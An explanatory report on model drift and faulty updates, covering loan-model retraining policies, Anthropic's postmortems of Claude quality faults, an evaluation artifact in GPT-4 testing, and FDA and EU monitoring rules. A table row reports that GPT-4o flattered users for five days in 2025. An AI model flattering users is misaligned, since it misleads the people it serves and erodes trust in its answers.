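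Retraining costs money and requires new tests, so operators must also decide how often to retrain. Rahman and Tabassum compared four retraining policies in their simulation with American loans from 2010 to 2018. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates.

| Policy | Updates in nine years | Average AUROC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
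| Never update | None | 0.608 | 0.035 |
| Recalibrate every year | 9 recalibrations | 0.608 | 0.026 |
| Retrain every year | 9 retrainings | 0.661 | 0.025 |
| Update when drift and performance cross set limits | 1 retraining, 2 recalibrations | 0.641 | 0.032 |

The last policy made far fewer updates than yearly retraining and achieved about three-fifths of its AUROC gain. However, Rahman and Tabassum chose the policy's limits after seeing how much the data drifted over the whole period, which no bank could know in advance. The simulation also used each year's loans for the next year's update, although a loan can default long after that. Yearly recalibration lowered the average error but made the error vary more from year to year, perhaps because each adjustment also fitted the quirks of a single year.

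Retraining one model can make a larger system worse, even when that model's average error falls. Wang and Machida, in *Exploiting the Availability-Continuity Trade-off in Imperfect Retraining of Machine Learning Systems*, studied a system in which one model judges distance from a pair of photographs and a second uses the result to locate cars. A new version of the first model reduced its average error from 1.28 to 1.21. But it was more accurate for objects within ten metres and less accurate for those beyond twenty, and most cars are further away. The second model's score for locating cars in three dimensions fell from 44.75 to 42.62, even after the researchers retrained it to work with the new version.

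In a second experiment, a better model for extracting features from text barely lowered the accuracy of the whole system, from 92.4% to 92.1%, but accuracy on posts about crime fell from 91.7% to 86.0%. Both experiments show why operators should test the whole system after replacing one part. They don't measure how often routine retraining goes wrong, because Wang and Machida changed the training objective in one case and the type of model in the other, rather than training on newer data.

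### Updates that made Claude worse

Language models and the software that runs them change often. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three software faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August and at first sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misdirected.

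The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third, like part of the Patriot's timing error, came from an attempted improvement. Engineers removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, but the workaround had also been masking a deeper fault that sometimes discarded the most probable next word.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the usual ones and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its tests had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

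A rough calculation shows why the first fault was so hard to see. Suppose 10% of answers are normally bad, and every misdirected request gets a bad one. With 0.8% of requests misdirected, the share of bad answers rises to

0.992 × 10% + 0.008 × 100% ≈ 10.7%

A test of 1,000 answers would not reliably detect the change, because its margin of error is nearly two percentage points either way. A test run on correctly configured servers would not detect it at all. Anthropic has since said it will test continuously on the systems its customers use.

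Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a new round of complaints, lasting a month in spring 2026, to three more changes. One was a deliberate decision to have the model reason less by default, to shorten users' waits. The one that sounds most harmful was a fault that kept deleting the model's record of its own reasoning, which made it forgetful and repetitive. It had passed several human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. When Anthropic later had its models review the faulty code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the mistake and Opus 4.6 did not, so better models may help companies catch such faults earlier.

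The table shows how long each change lasted, including OpenAI's.

| Change | Began | Days until reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | 24 April 2025 | 5 |
| Claude requests go to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 30 until the fix began to roll out, at least 42 until it reached every service |
| Claude's answers contain stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 8 |
| Claude sometimes loses the most probable word | Late August 2025 | About 10 for the first model corrected |
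| Claude Code reasons less by default | 4 March 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code loses its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Code has to keep its answers short | 16 April 2026 | 4 |

Six of the seven faults lasted between a few days and about five weeks. The seventh, the misdirected requests, took at least six weeks to stop everywhere, much less than the nearly two years that Michigan's fraud system ran. But the table includes only faults that the companies found and chose to describe. They presumably correct many small faults within hours without mentioning them, and any undiscovered faults may still be continuing. In every case in the table, complaints or feedback from users helped the company recognise the problem. A hospital with one model and a few hundred patients a week has far fewer people who could report a fault.

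Users can also mistake a change in behaviour for a decline in ability. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version almost always answered that a number was prime and the June version almost always that it was not, so neither could really tell. The test showed a large change in behaviour, but it did not show that the model had lost an ability. The change could still have been a serious problem for someone whose software depended on the old behaviour.

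### What the rules require

Regulators have begun to write rules for systems that change after approval. In the United States, a medical device maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker does not need to apply again for each change in it.

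This makes it easier to retrain an outdated model, and it requires the maker to decide on the tests beforehand. But the plan covers only changes that the maker intends, not a slow loss of accuracy in an unchanged model. The guidance is also advisory, and the FDA's December 2024 version is labeled "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations".

The European Union's AI Act goes further on monitoring. Article 72 requires companies that supply high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. These duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

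### How much monitoring happens

There is little evidence on how many operators monitor their systems. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 100 academic papers and 36 other sources, such as blog posts and white papers. These mostly describe monitoring methods, not how widely people use them. The reviewers found that accuracy and drift get much more attention than matters such as fairness, and that there are few automated tools operators can adapt to their own systems. They also mention an earlier review, which found little evidence or practical guidance on how to monitor systems in healthcare.

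The medical studies discussed earlier suggest that many hospitals would struggle to detect a decline in a model's accuracy, since hardly any published work compares accuracy before and after deployment.

Operators do not always correct a fault, even when it is known. More than 100 healthcare organisations had not replaced Epic's first sepsis model about three years after the company released a better one.
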